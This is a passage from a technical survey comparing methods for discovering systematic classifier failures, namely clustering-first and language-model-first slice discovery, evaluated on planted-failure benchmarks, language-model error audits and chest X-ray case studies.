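Planting failures in a model is difficult. When Plumb and colleagues left every image that a model was meant to fail on out of its training data, the models still handled those images about as well as others in all 50 attempts. Mislabeling 30% of those images produced all the intended failures in only 5 of 50 models. The researchers had to mislabel every such image, which is unlikely to happen in real data. Yu and colleagues found that some dcbench models did better than average on slices where they were supposed to fail, so the team used only the worst slice in each setting.

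### Scores on dcbench

The usual score is *precision-at-10*, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. A method may return many groups, so *CB-SLICE* defines the score by matching each planted slice with the group that fits it best. For $t$ planted slices,

$$\text{precision-at-10} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max_j \frac{\text{members of slice } i \text{ in the top ten of group } j}{10}.$$

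Taking the best match favors methods that return many groups. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the data, a random group of ten examples would score 10% on average, but the best of ten such groups would average about 26%.

The table shows the results of two tests on photographs. Yu and colleagues used 886 settings from dcbench, and the InfEmbed team compared its method with Domino on the full benchmark.

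| Test | Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD team | MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| MCSD team | Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD team | Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| MCSD team | PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| InfEmbed team | InfEmbed | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| InfEmbed team | Domino | 45% | 40% | 60% |

MCSD beat Domino by 9 to 11 points on every type of slice. InfEmbed beat Domino by 7 to 25 points on photographs and also did better on X-rays, but Domino did better on noisy labels in recordings of brain activity, 90% to 81%. The table doesn't support ranking InfEmbed above MCSD, because Domino's score on rare slices differs by more than 12 points between the two tests.

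There are also reasons to be cautious about PlaneSpot's poor result. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings for the image tests, so PlaneSpot did not have the audited model's own representation, which is central to its design. They also scored only one group per method, so PlaneSpot and Domino got no credit for a planted failure that appeared in their second group.

Another drawback of precision-at-10 is that ten correct examples can still misrepresent the failure. Plumb and colleagues point to published examples from Domino in which the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the returned portraits all showed men wearing glasses. Each portrait counts as correct, yet someone looking at them could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against men. User studies would have to measure how often people draw such conclusions.

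### A test with every failure known

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test that uses computer-drawn images of squares, circles, rectangles and text. A model has to detect whether an image contains a square. The researchers planted each failure by mislabeling all the training images that shared a certain combination of features, such as a striped blue square with text on a speckled background. The trained models were almost always wrong on these images and right on 99% of the others, so the researchers could count any group outside the planted failures as a false lead.

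Each of the 100 models had one to three planted failures, and each method could return ten groups of images. To decide whether a method had found a failure, only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that failure were counted. The failure was found if those groups together contained at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues also ran a version with photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The fourth method in the table, Barlow, uses decision trees.

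| Method | Failures found, drawn shapes | False groups, drawn shapes | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot came last in Yu and colleagues' test and first in this one, which its developers ran. In this test, it had the representation it was designed for, and all its groups counted toward its score. In a partial repeat of the test with drawn shapes, the InfEmbed team found 91% of planted failures with InfEmbed and 85% with PlaneSpot. InfEmbed also returned more false groups, 15% compared with 7%, so some of its gain came with more work for whoever checks the groups.

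The reported share of false groups is probably too low for all the methods, because Plumb and colleagues counted only the groups down to the last one that contributed to a find and left out models for which a method found nothing. A person working through all ten groups would see more false leads. They also tuned each method on 20 models with known failures, which an auditor of a real model doesn't have. The tuning matters a lot. Spotlight found 88% of the failures in the tuning set when its minimum group weight was 0.01 or 0.02, but only about half as many at 0.005 or 0.04.

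Every method did worse when a model had more than one planted failure, often because it merged several failures into one group. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten models where PlaneSpot had done this, and in eight of them the failures were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map. The clustering algorithm had joined failures that the embedding kept apart. A person looking at the map could have separated them, which is a reason to have someone inspect it before the software fixes the groups.

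Specific failures were also harder to find. On photographs, the methods did better on a failure like "zebras" than on one like "elephants with people", partly because the narrower failure has fewer examples.

### Running time

Yu and colleagues timed four of the methods on CelebA portraits, separately for people with and without blond hair.

| Method | 3,056 portraits | 16,811 portraits |
|---|---|---|
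| Domino | 1.3 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| PlaneSpot | 7.1 seconds | 45.3 seconds |
| Spotlight | 16.8 seconds | 93.0 seconds |
| MCSD | 39.1 seconds | 171.0 seconds |

Even MCSD, the slowest, took only three and a half minutes for all 19,867 portraits, while Bias-to-Text took about half an hour to caption the same number. The comparison is rough, because the hardware may differ and the table doesn't list embedding time separately. Still, running a clustering method alongside a language-first audit adds little computing time.

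InfEmbed requires more computation than Domino. Its slow step is approximating the Hessian, which took 500 rounds of calculation with the model's gradients in most of the InfEmbed paper's experiments. It also requires the model's parameters and training data. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so someone can use it on a commercial model available only through an online service.

### Failures that the tests cannot score

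To plant a failure and score whether a method finds it, researchers need to know which examples belong to that failure. They use existing labels to identify them: CelebA's attributes, ImageNet's subclasses or the features that SpotCheck draws. Every planted failure in these tests therefore has a description, usually a short one. The tests measure how well clustering finds such failures without advance information about them, but they don't cover failures that nobody could describe. Zhang and colleagues add that most such benchmarks cover only whole-image classification and simple misleading correlations.

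A method can even lose points for finding a real failure that the dataset has no label for. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on a CelebA classifier with no planted failures. Among people without blond hair, it returned a group of women in photographs with a vintage, 20th-century look. The classifier was right on 75.7% of them, compared with 98.2% of everyone without blond hair. CelebA has no attribute for vintage style, so in a test with a planted failure this group would have counted as a mistake.

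*Domino* anticipated this problem and used simulated models as well as trained ones. The simulated models' errors outside the planted slice were random, so there was probably no other pattern to find. Using them makes the scoring fairer but removes the natural failures that an audit is meant to discover.

One SpotCheck feature, whether the square is in the upper or lower half of the image, resembles the kind of detail captions leave out. All four methods were less likely to find planted failures that depended on it. This is only one feature, and it is easy to put into words, but the result is a reason not to assume that clustering will catch whatever captions miss.

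Yu and colleagues propose a measure of coherence that needs no labels. Their *manifold compactness* is the average number of neighbors that a group's members have inside the group. On dcbench it ranked the methods in nearly the same order as precision-at-10. MCSD's high score on this measure means little because MCSD was built to maximize it. The measure also depends on the embedding. If a failure's members share something that the embedding doesn't represent, they won't be neighbors, and the group will look incoherent.

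Retraining with more examples from a discovered group can show whether the group matters. Yu and colleagues retrained the CelebA classifier with extra portraits of blond men, whom MCSD had also identified, and of women from the vintage group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while the same number of random portraits raised it only to 42.4%. But they defined the worst group by CelebA's attributes, so most of the gain probably came from fixing the failure on blond men, which has a name, rather than the one on the vintage group.

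For natural failures without labels, the most direct check is to describe the group and collect new examples. Plumb and colleagues did this for a classifier that recognizes the tench, a freshwater fish. Earlier research had suggested that the classifier depended on a person holding the fish. On a two-dimensional map of the classifier's representation, they saw that it was also confident about tench in nets, but less confident about tench underwater. They then collected 40 new photographs from the web for each of these three settings. The classifier recognized all 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. Five misses in 40 is weak evidence, but it supports describing the failure more narrowly, as missing tench underwater rather than tench that nobody is holding.

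## Head-to-head comparisons of describing first and clustering first

Researchers use planted failures to compare clustering methods with one another. Several teams have also compared clustering with asking a language model, using the same errors for both. In a test where the failures already had names, showing a language model the errors worked best overall. Starting from numerical features worked better in research that counted any pattern that predicted the outcome, whether or not it already had a name. Results on photographs are mixed.

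### Recovering failures that have names

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to teach people when to distrust a language model had failed. Mozannar and colleagues had clustered a model's errors, used a language model to describe the clusters, and taught users the descriptions. To test whether poor descriptions were the cause, Stringham and colleagues needed failure patterns that they already knew.

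They took these from labels that people had given to test questions. MathCAMPS is a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, each matched to one of 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam whose questions come sorted by subject. For the group of questions under each label, the researchers computed

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}.$$

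Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes, 40 of them on a group of 100 fraction problems. The group has a coverage of 20% (40 of the 200 mistakes) and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 wrong answers to 60 right ones). A label counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong.

Four methods then tried to recover the known patterns:

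- *Direct prompting* gives GPT-4o all the questions that the audited model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- *D5* shows GPT-4o wrong and right cases side by side, asks how they differ, and checks each proposed difference on samples of both.
- *IntegrAI*, the method from the earlier attempt, searches the embedding for regions with many errors. GPT-4o describes each region and revises the description using counterexamples, which are questions that resemble the description but lie outside the region.
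- *Mapper graphs* sort the embeddings by length into 100 overlapping bands, cluster the questions within each band, and link clusters that share members. The method merges linked clusters for as long as error ratio times coverage keeps rising. GPT-4o then describes the errors in each merged cluster.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's score is its highest rating for each pattern, averaged over the patterns. For direct prompting, a human judge's ratings differed from o3-mini's by 0.05 on average.

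| Audited model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | no score |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
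| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

According to Stringham and colleagues, a description that scores 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. Direct prompting came near 4 in several settings and passed it in one. IntegrAI's highest score was 3.25, on Claude Opus's errors when it also had the model's written reasoning.

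Mapper graphs, a clustering method, scored higher on average than D5, one of the two language-first methods, though. Over the six settings with a score for every method, direct prompting averages 3.68, Mapper graphs 3.25, D5 3.04 and IntegrAI 2.88.

Mapper graphs and direct prompting make the most informative comparison because both have GPT-4o describe errors using the same basic prompt, but direct prompting shows it all the errors at once and Mapper graphs show it one cluster at a time. Clustering first helped with Claude Sonnet's errors and hurt in four settings. On MMLU mathematics, the difference of 0.06 is smaller than the variation between runs of the scorer. The reported variation covers only repeated scoring, so rerunning the methods might change more of the ranking.

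Adding the audited model's reasoning raised direct prompting's score from 2.86 to 3.48 on Claude Sonnet's errors but lowered it from 3.92 to 3.00 on Claude Opus's. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to drift toward general remarks about how complex a problem was or how many steps it took.

### What the labels favor

Like the tests with planted failures, this one counts a pattern only if someone has already named it, which favors methods that start from words. A cluster that captured a real failure cutting across the standards, such as problems that include an irrelevant number, would not count. MMLU's subject names and the school standards were probably also in GPT-4o's training data, since both are public.

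On MMLU mathematics, a method could score well by listing the topics of the questions, without learning anything about where the model does worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly on all five subjects, so all five counted as known patterns, and together they cover every error. The two highest scores in the table both come from this setting. D5 may have done poorly there because it looks for what separates wrong answers from right ones, and the topic hardly separates them. IntegrAI was at a disadvantage because the researchers limited each of its regions to 20% of the data, while the largest of five subjects must contain at least a fifth of the questions.

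Direct prompting leaves out the questions that the model got right, so it can't distinguish an error-prone topic from a common one. The score measures only how well a method recovers the known patterns, so a method can add false failure hypotheses without losing points. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to compare the full lists that the methods produce. They also gave D5 and IntegrAI the number of patterns to return, which someone auditing a new model wouldn't know.

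A good cluster can also score low because it is poorly described. For abstract algebra, one of direct prompting's descriptions mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, and scored 4. IntegrAI's description referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" and scored 3. Its region may have consisted mostly of abstract algebra questions that GPT-4o then described vaguely. Every question has a label, so checking the labels in each region would show whether this happened, but o3-mini rated only the text of the descriptions.

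The test gives a good reason to try direct prompting first, since direct prompting is simple and recovers ordinary topics well. The test provides little evidence about failures without names.

### Teaching people imperfect descriptions

Even vague descriptions can be useful. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, the earlier study's descriptions that came from IntegrAI rather than direct prompting. Participants decided whether they would use the model on each of 20 MMLU questions, then judged the same questions again after learning the descriptions. Eighteen got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

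The earlier study found no benefit because it measured whether people answered more questions correctly with the model's help. Someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone. However, the new study had no comparison group that went without the teaching, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice.

The loose wording also did harm, because a description that covers too much can mislead people even if the cluster behind it is sound. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They predicted failure on those questions 16 times before the teaching and 3 times afterwards.

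### Learning features first and naming them afterwards

The best evidence for starting from numbers comes from *sparse autoencoders*, neural networks that learn to rebuild each embedding from a long list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which must be zero for any one input. Because each input can use only a few features, a feature often corresponds to a single recognizable property, such as a mention of cats.

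HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoder features to explain an outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarizes the method. A sparse autoencoder turns each text's embedding into features, a statistical model selects those that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes how texts that strongly activate a selected feature differ from texts that don't activate it. That description becomes the hypothesis. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives these examples: headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more engagement, and reviews that mention food safety were associated with lower restaurant ratings.

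Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, and that human raters found them more helpful. HypotheSAEs also beat a version that selected dimensions of the embedding directly, which suggests that the sparse features help. *Position* shares authors with the HypotheSAEs paper, so this is partly the developers' own account.

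The result doesn't contradict the test on MathCAMPS and MMLU, because the scoring differs. That test gave a description points for matching a label someone had already written, whereas here a hypothesis about headlines counts if headlines with the property actually get more or less engagement. This scoring is closer to what an auditor wants, though the outcome was a property of the texts or their readers, not a model's errors.

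Peng and colleagues describe an example closer to auditing, in which Tjuatja and Neubig used sparse autoencoders to find how the outputs of two sizes of the same language model differ. The larger model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". A language model asked to guess the differences would be unlikely to list that one.

Peng and colleagues argue more generally that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts even though they do badly with known ones. In one evaluation they cite, classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did no better than classifiers built on the original representation. The evaluation used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Rebuilding an embedding from a few features loses information, which matters when the concept is already known. The loss matters less for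 discovery, because once a hypothesis is in words, a person or a language model can test it by labeling the data afresh, without using the features.

They use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance, though it may be familiar once found, as surprise is. The evidence therefore supports using numerical features to find failures that an auditor doesn't think of, but not yet to find failures that are hard to describe.

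### When language leads the search in photographs

In images, the case for language comes from Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*. Their method begins with numbers but lets a language model decide what the failures are. It translates the classifier's representation of each image into a space shared with text and computes

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(\Phi(X)) \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(\Phi(X)) \mid \text{wrong}],$$

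where $\Phi(X)$ is the representation of image $X$ and $\pi$ is the learned translation. The difference $\Delta$ points toward whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to it from a collection of captions or medical reports. GPT-4o reads those sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. Software then checks whether the classifier does worse on images without each attribute.

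For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences often mentioned boats, docks and the ocean, and one hypothesis was about flying. The classifier recognized 97.3% of the waterbirds that appeared to be flying and 68.6% of the rest. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER identified known failures more precisely than Domino and FACTS, two methods that cluster first. Before clustering, FACTS trains the classifier to rely more heavily on misleading clues.

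LADDER needs a collection of text that mentions the relevant property, although the text doesn't have to describe the same images. In one demonstration, LADDER found that a classifier depended on a yellow box being to the left of a red one, because the captions stated the boxes' positions. Kamath and colleagues found that ordinary captions rarely state positions. For photographs, descriptions written by a vision-language model worked about as well as captions, but for chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better.

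Averaging all the mistakes can also hide less common causes. If nine-tenths of the mistakes have one cause and one-tenth have another, the smaller group contributes only a tenth of the average, so sentences about it may never be listed. A clustering method can treat the two groups separately.

LADDER can use information that isn't in the image. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the records attached to mammograms, it proposed age as a factor, and the classifier was 19.5 percentage points more accurate for patients over 70 than for other patients. A clustering method that sees only the image could easily miss this, though a table of accuracy by age would also show it.

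Zhang and colleagues later found a different ranking. They tested several methods, including their own GH-ESD (called SliceLens in an earlier version), on three sets of photographs with known failures. ViG-FACTS adds visual grounding to FACTS, which means it ties the bias to particular parts of the image. The scores are precision-at-10. NICO++ has three versions, in which the misleading clue becomes steadily stronger.

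| Method | Starts with | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Clusters | 100% | 90% | 24%, 25%, 27% |
| FACTS | Clusters | 100% | 90% | 56%, 60%, 62% |
| ViG-FACTS | Clusters | 100% | 100% | 60%, 67%, 65% |
| Bias-to-Text | Language | 92% | 64% | not reported |
| LADDER | Language | 86% | 85% | 32%, 52%, 54% |
| GH-ESD | Language | 100% | 100% | 64%, 66%, 69% |

Domino and FACTS both beat LADDER on Waterbirds and CelebA, the reverse of what LADDER's developers found. Different settings might explain the conflict, and each team was testing its own method against competitors. One of the two best methods in the table describes first and the other clusters first, yet they score almost the same, so these results don't show that either order is better in general.

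The choice made even less difference when Zhang and colleagues used the discovered groups to repair a classifier. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was between 88.9% and 90.4% for LADDER, Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD, which is within the variation between runs. On CelebA, it ranged from 60.0% for FACTS to 88.2% for GH-ESD, but LADDER used a different repair procedure from the others.

### Two hybrids

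Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, combine description and clustering to audit language models. Their method, ProbeLLM, writes new questions with answers that it can check, partly by exploring new topics and partly by varying questions that the model has already failed. It then groups the failures in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
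2. An embedding model turns the question and this description into one embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups and marks everything else as noise.
4. A language model names each group after seeing a few typical failures, together with failures from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the model got right.

The error description is included because embeddings of questions alone tend to group them by topic. A model may fail two algebra questions for unrelated reasons, while it may fail an algebra question and a history question because it ignored a "not" in both. The pairs in the last step keep the name from becoming too broad. If the model fails on percentages applied twice but gets a similar question with one percentage right, "problems with percentages" is the wrong name.

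Five annotators checked the results. They looked at sets of four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the cluster names between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. However, they may sometimes have identified the odd failure by its topic alone. They also judged each name by a few representative failures, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well it fits the rest of the cluster.

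In ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2 describes every error before clustering starts, so the clustering isn't caption-free. If GPT-5.2 gives the same description to two errors with different causes, their embeddings move closer together.

GH-ESD instead starts from hypotheses in words and uses a vision-language model to check them against the images. For example, it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which errors didn't rise consistently with how well the images matched the description.

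To test it, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from the mistakes of real models that locate objects in photographs. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone reached a precision-at-10 of 62%, and those derived from captions of the images reached 21%. Together they reached 73%, so the captions added 11 points to general knowledge alone. An adapted version of FACTS reached 28%, but the adaptation required counting a whole image as wrong if any object in it was wrong.

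GH-ESD's steepest-slope rule had a combined score for precision and recall of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 for a stricter rule based on rank correlation with a test for statistical significance. The earlier worry that the steepest-slope rule lets noisy hypotheses through therefore mattered little here.

However, the benchmark favors language-based methods. Three experts examined the models' errors and wrote 42 hypotheses, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. When an error matched none of the hypotheses, the team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This makes scoring cleaner but removes every failure that the experts didn't put into words.

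### Who writes the name

Domino picks its names from a list of phrases, but the newer methods that cluster or learn features first use a language model for this step.

| Method | What it groups or selects | What the language model sees when it writes the name |
|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | Embeddings of questions | Examples from the region, then counterexamples |
| Mapper graphs | Embeddings of questions | Only the errors in the cluster |
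| HypotheSAEs | Features learned from embeddings | Texts with and without the feature |
| ProbeLLM | Embeddings of questions and error descriptions | Typical failures, and edge failures paired with successes |

A failure that is hard to describe can therefore be grouped by the clustering and still get a vague or wrong name at the end of the audit. This is better than missing it at the start, because someone can still open the group and inspect its members, whereas a property missing from every caption produces no group at all. But it helps only if the software shows the members. An engineer who received only a list of names would probably skip "complex mathematical problem-solving" and never see the questions in that group.

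*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to catch bad names for sparse autoencoder features. A language model reads only a feature's name and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity measures how well the name fits. The same idea works for clusters. If a cluster has 50 failures and its name fits only 20, the other 30 are a good reason to have a person look at the cluster.

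### Failures that join no cluster

K-means puts every example into a group, even if it doesn't fit, but HDBSCAN leaves out examples that lie in no dense region, so those failures are never named. In Huang and colleagues' results for five audited models, between 31.7% and 50.5% of the discovered test cases counted as noise. The share was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where ProbeLLM put about 150 failures into 11 clusters and left out roughly as many.

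Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate, meaning that few cases fall outside every cluster, as a sign of clean results. Two earlier methods had higher rates, of 61% and 77%. But most unclustered cases are probably real mistakes, because a human check found about 94% of the reference answers correct. Some are isolated, and others may belong to a systematic failure with too few examples so far to form a dense region.

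Mapper graphs and IntegrAI also leave out failures, because they return only a fixed number of groups. In Mapper graphs, a small group with a high error ratio can rank below a larger one because its coverage is low.

Which failures HDBSCAN labels as noise also depends on its settings. Huang and colleagues reran it with 25 combinations of its two main settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination shared one under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the audited model. Rerunning the clustering with a smaller minimum group size can therefore place some of the noise failures in groups with little extra work, at the risk of grouping failures that are similar only by chance.

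## Failure groups without names in medical images

A vague name does little harm if someone can look at a failure group's members and see what they share. Seeing this is harder with medical images, because a classifier's mistakes often follow from how the hospital took the image, such as which machine it used, how noisy the image was, or what tubes and wires were on the patient. Reports and records rarely mention these details. In several studies, people named a failure group soon after looking at the images, but in one of the newest, nobody has found a name yet.

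### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor that look different and carry different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognized subsets like these, any of which can be an error slice.

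Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors usually treat it with a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing a classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. After labeling the drains, the team found an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap wasn't visible in the overall AUROC of 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

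Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked whether k-means could have revealed the problem. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, so someone comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The classifier did much better when the image showed metal hardware, but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%).

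The team also had an expert list and label the important subsets in advance. They note that this can't protect against a subset the expert leaves out. Asking a language model for failure hypotheses has the same weakness.

### From a group to an explanation

Chest X-ray classifiers often do better on one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by clustering the classifier's representations of the X-rays. They clustered patients with and without the disease separately, then compared the groups on which the classifier did best and worst.

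For pneumothorax, the researchers suspected that drains contributed to the classifier's performance gap between men and women. The classifier was more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had drains, compared with 14.7% of women. The classifier's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on the ordinary test set, but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes. They conclude that drains cause much of the gap. However, only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so a smaller gap could remain undetected.

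Drains were already a known problem, but the clusters revealed a new one for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers noticed heart monitor cables when they looked at the best and worst groups, and they labeled 100 images from each group to check. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. The classifier seems to treat the cables as a sign of disease.

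Checking this idea took 400 new labels rather than one for every image in the collection. The labelers weren't radiologists, and the balancing test was not repeated for cables, so the link to the gap between men and women remains a hypothesis. The failure is easy to describe, since "cables" is an ordinary word, but nobody had thought of it.

### Adding reports and records

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tried to automate naming the groups. They ran Domino's clustering on embeddings of the X-ray, the radiologist's report and the metadata (recorded details such as the camera's position). Software then searched for words more typical of a group's misclassified members than of correctly classified images from the same class.

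They planted three failures, one on X-rays with medical devices, one on side views and one on frontal views, and retrained the classifier 100 times for each. The table shows the average precision-at-10.

| Information used for clustering | Devices (misleading correlation) | Side views (rare in training) | Frontal views (noisy labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 56.7% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Report | 57.8% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
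| Metadata | 53.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Image and metadata | 63.8% | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| All three | 56.8% | 74.2% | 51.3% |
| All mistakes, no clustering | 47.2% | 30.1% | 67.2% |

The 90.9% is less impressive than it looks because the metadata include the view. With noisy labels, clustering the images did no better than treating all the mistakes as one group, and clustering the metadata produced no valid group in more than half of the runs.

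The software often returned good words, such as "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. For the frontal views it returned "portable", because X-rays from portable machines are usually frontal. That is a useful clue for a radiologist, but it could mislead an engineer who took it literally, as "window" could for the frosted photographs. Like the methods that rely on captions, this method can name a failure correctly only if the text mentions it.

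### Clustering by spatial frequency

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, used neither text nor embeddings. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Coarse waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, while fine waves carry edges, texture and noise. Halimi and colleagues averaged the strength of the waves over all directions to give each X-ray a profile,

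$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} |F(u,v)|,$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform and $\Omega(r)$ is the set of waves with frequency $r$. A higher $r$ means finer waves.

They defined the distance between two profiles as 1 minus their correlation, which compares shapes and ignores overall strength. Suppose an X-ray has the profile (8, 4, 2, 1), from coarse to fine. Doubling its contrast gives (16, 8, 4, 2), and adding fine noise to the original might give (8, 4, 2, 3). The straight-line distance from the original is 9.2 for the high-contrast version and 2.0 for the noisy one, while the correlation distance is 0 for the high-contrast version and about 0.05 for the noisy one.

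Halimi and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert for three lung conditions and tested them on X-rays pooled from four collections. They clustered the profiles and found that the AUROC varied more across clusters than across random groups with the same sizes and proportions of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for every number of clusters from two to ten and for three types of classifier.

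However, the comparison with random groups doesn't control for the hospital. The atelectasis classifier had an AUROC of 0.888 on a Spanish collection and 0.739 on one from Boston. If images from the two hospitals differ in sharpness or noise, the clusters will partly separate them by hospital, and grouping by hospital alone would also beat random groups.

A further test avoids this problem by clustering each collection separately. Halimi and colleagues merged all clusters with fewer than ten images into one outlier group. They tested three conditions in each of three collections from outside the training data. The outlier group's AUROC was lower than the collection's overall AUROC in seven of the nine cases, by as much as 0.209, and higher in the other two. For fluid around the lungs in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the outlier group's AUROC was 0.645, compared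 with 0.835 overall. Dividing the same X-rays by age, sex or view gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so checking these recorded attributes would not have revealed the outlier group's low AUROC.

The outliers are leftovers from many small clusters, so they are all unusual but may not resemble one another. That makes them a weak example of an error slice. AUROC also varies by chance in small groups. With 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. This test had no random groups for comparison.

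Halimi and colleagues conclude that visible or demographic differences alone don't readily explain the gaps. But their comparison with metadata covers only age, sex and view, for one condition in one collection, so the failure groups may still share something easy to name, such as the scanner model.

### Do embeddings hide these failures?

Halimi and colleagues also argue that clustering embeddings would miss such failures. They reason that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its representation suppresses the irregularities that cause the mistakes. They don't test this by clustering the same X-rays by embedding. Their closest comparison is with a detector that uses distances in a feature space to find outliers but doesn't group failures. The AUROC of its outliers differed from the overall figure by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.103 for the frequency outliers.

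If a classifier makes more errors on noisy X-rays of diseased patients than on clear ones, its final representation can't have completely suppressed the difference between them. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *No Subclass Left Behind* that the classifier's prediction depends only on that representation. If the noisy and clear X-rays had the same distribution there, the classifier would do equally well on both. The noisy X-rays must therefore lie at least partly apart from the clear ones, but they could still lie among failures with other causes. Clustering would then group the errors together without separating the noisy X-rays from the other failures.

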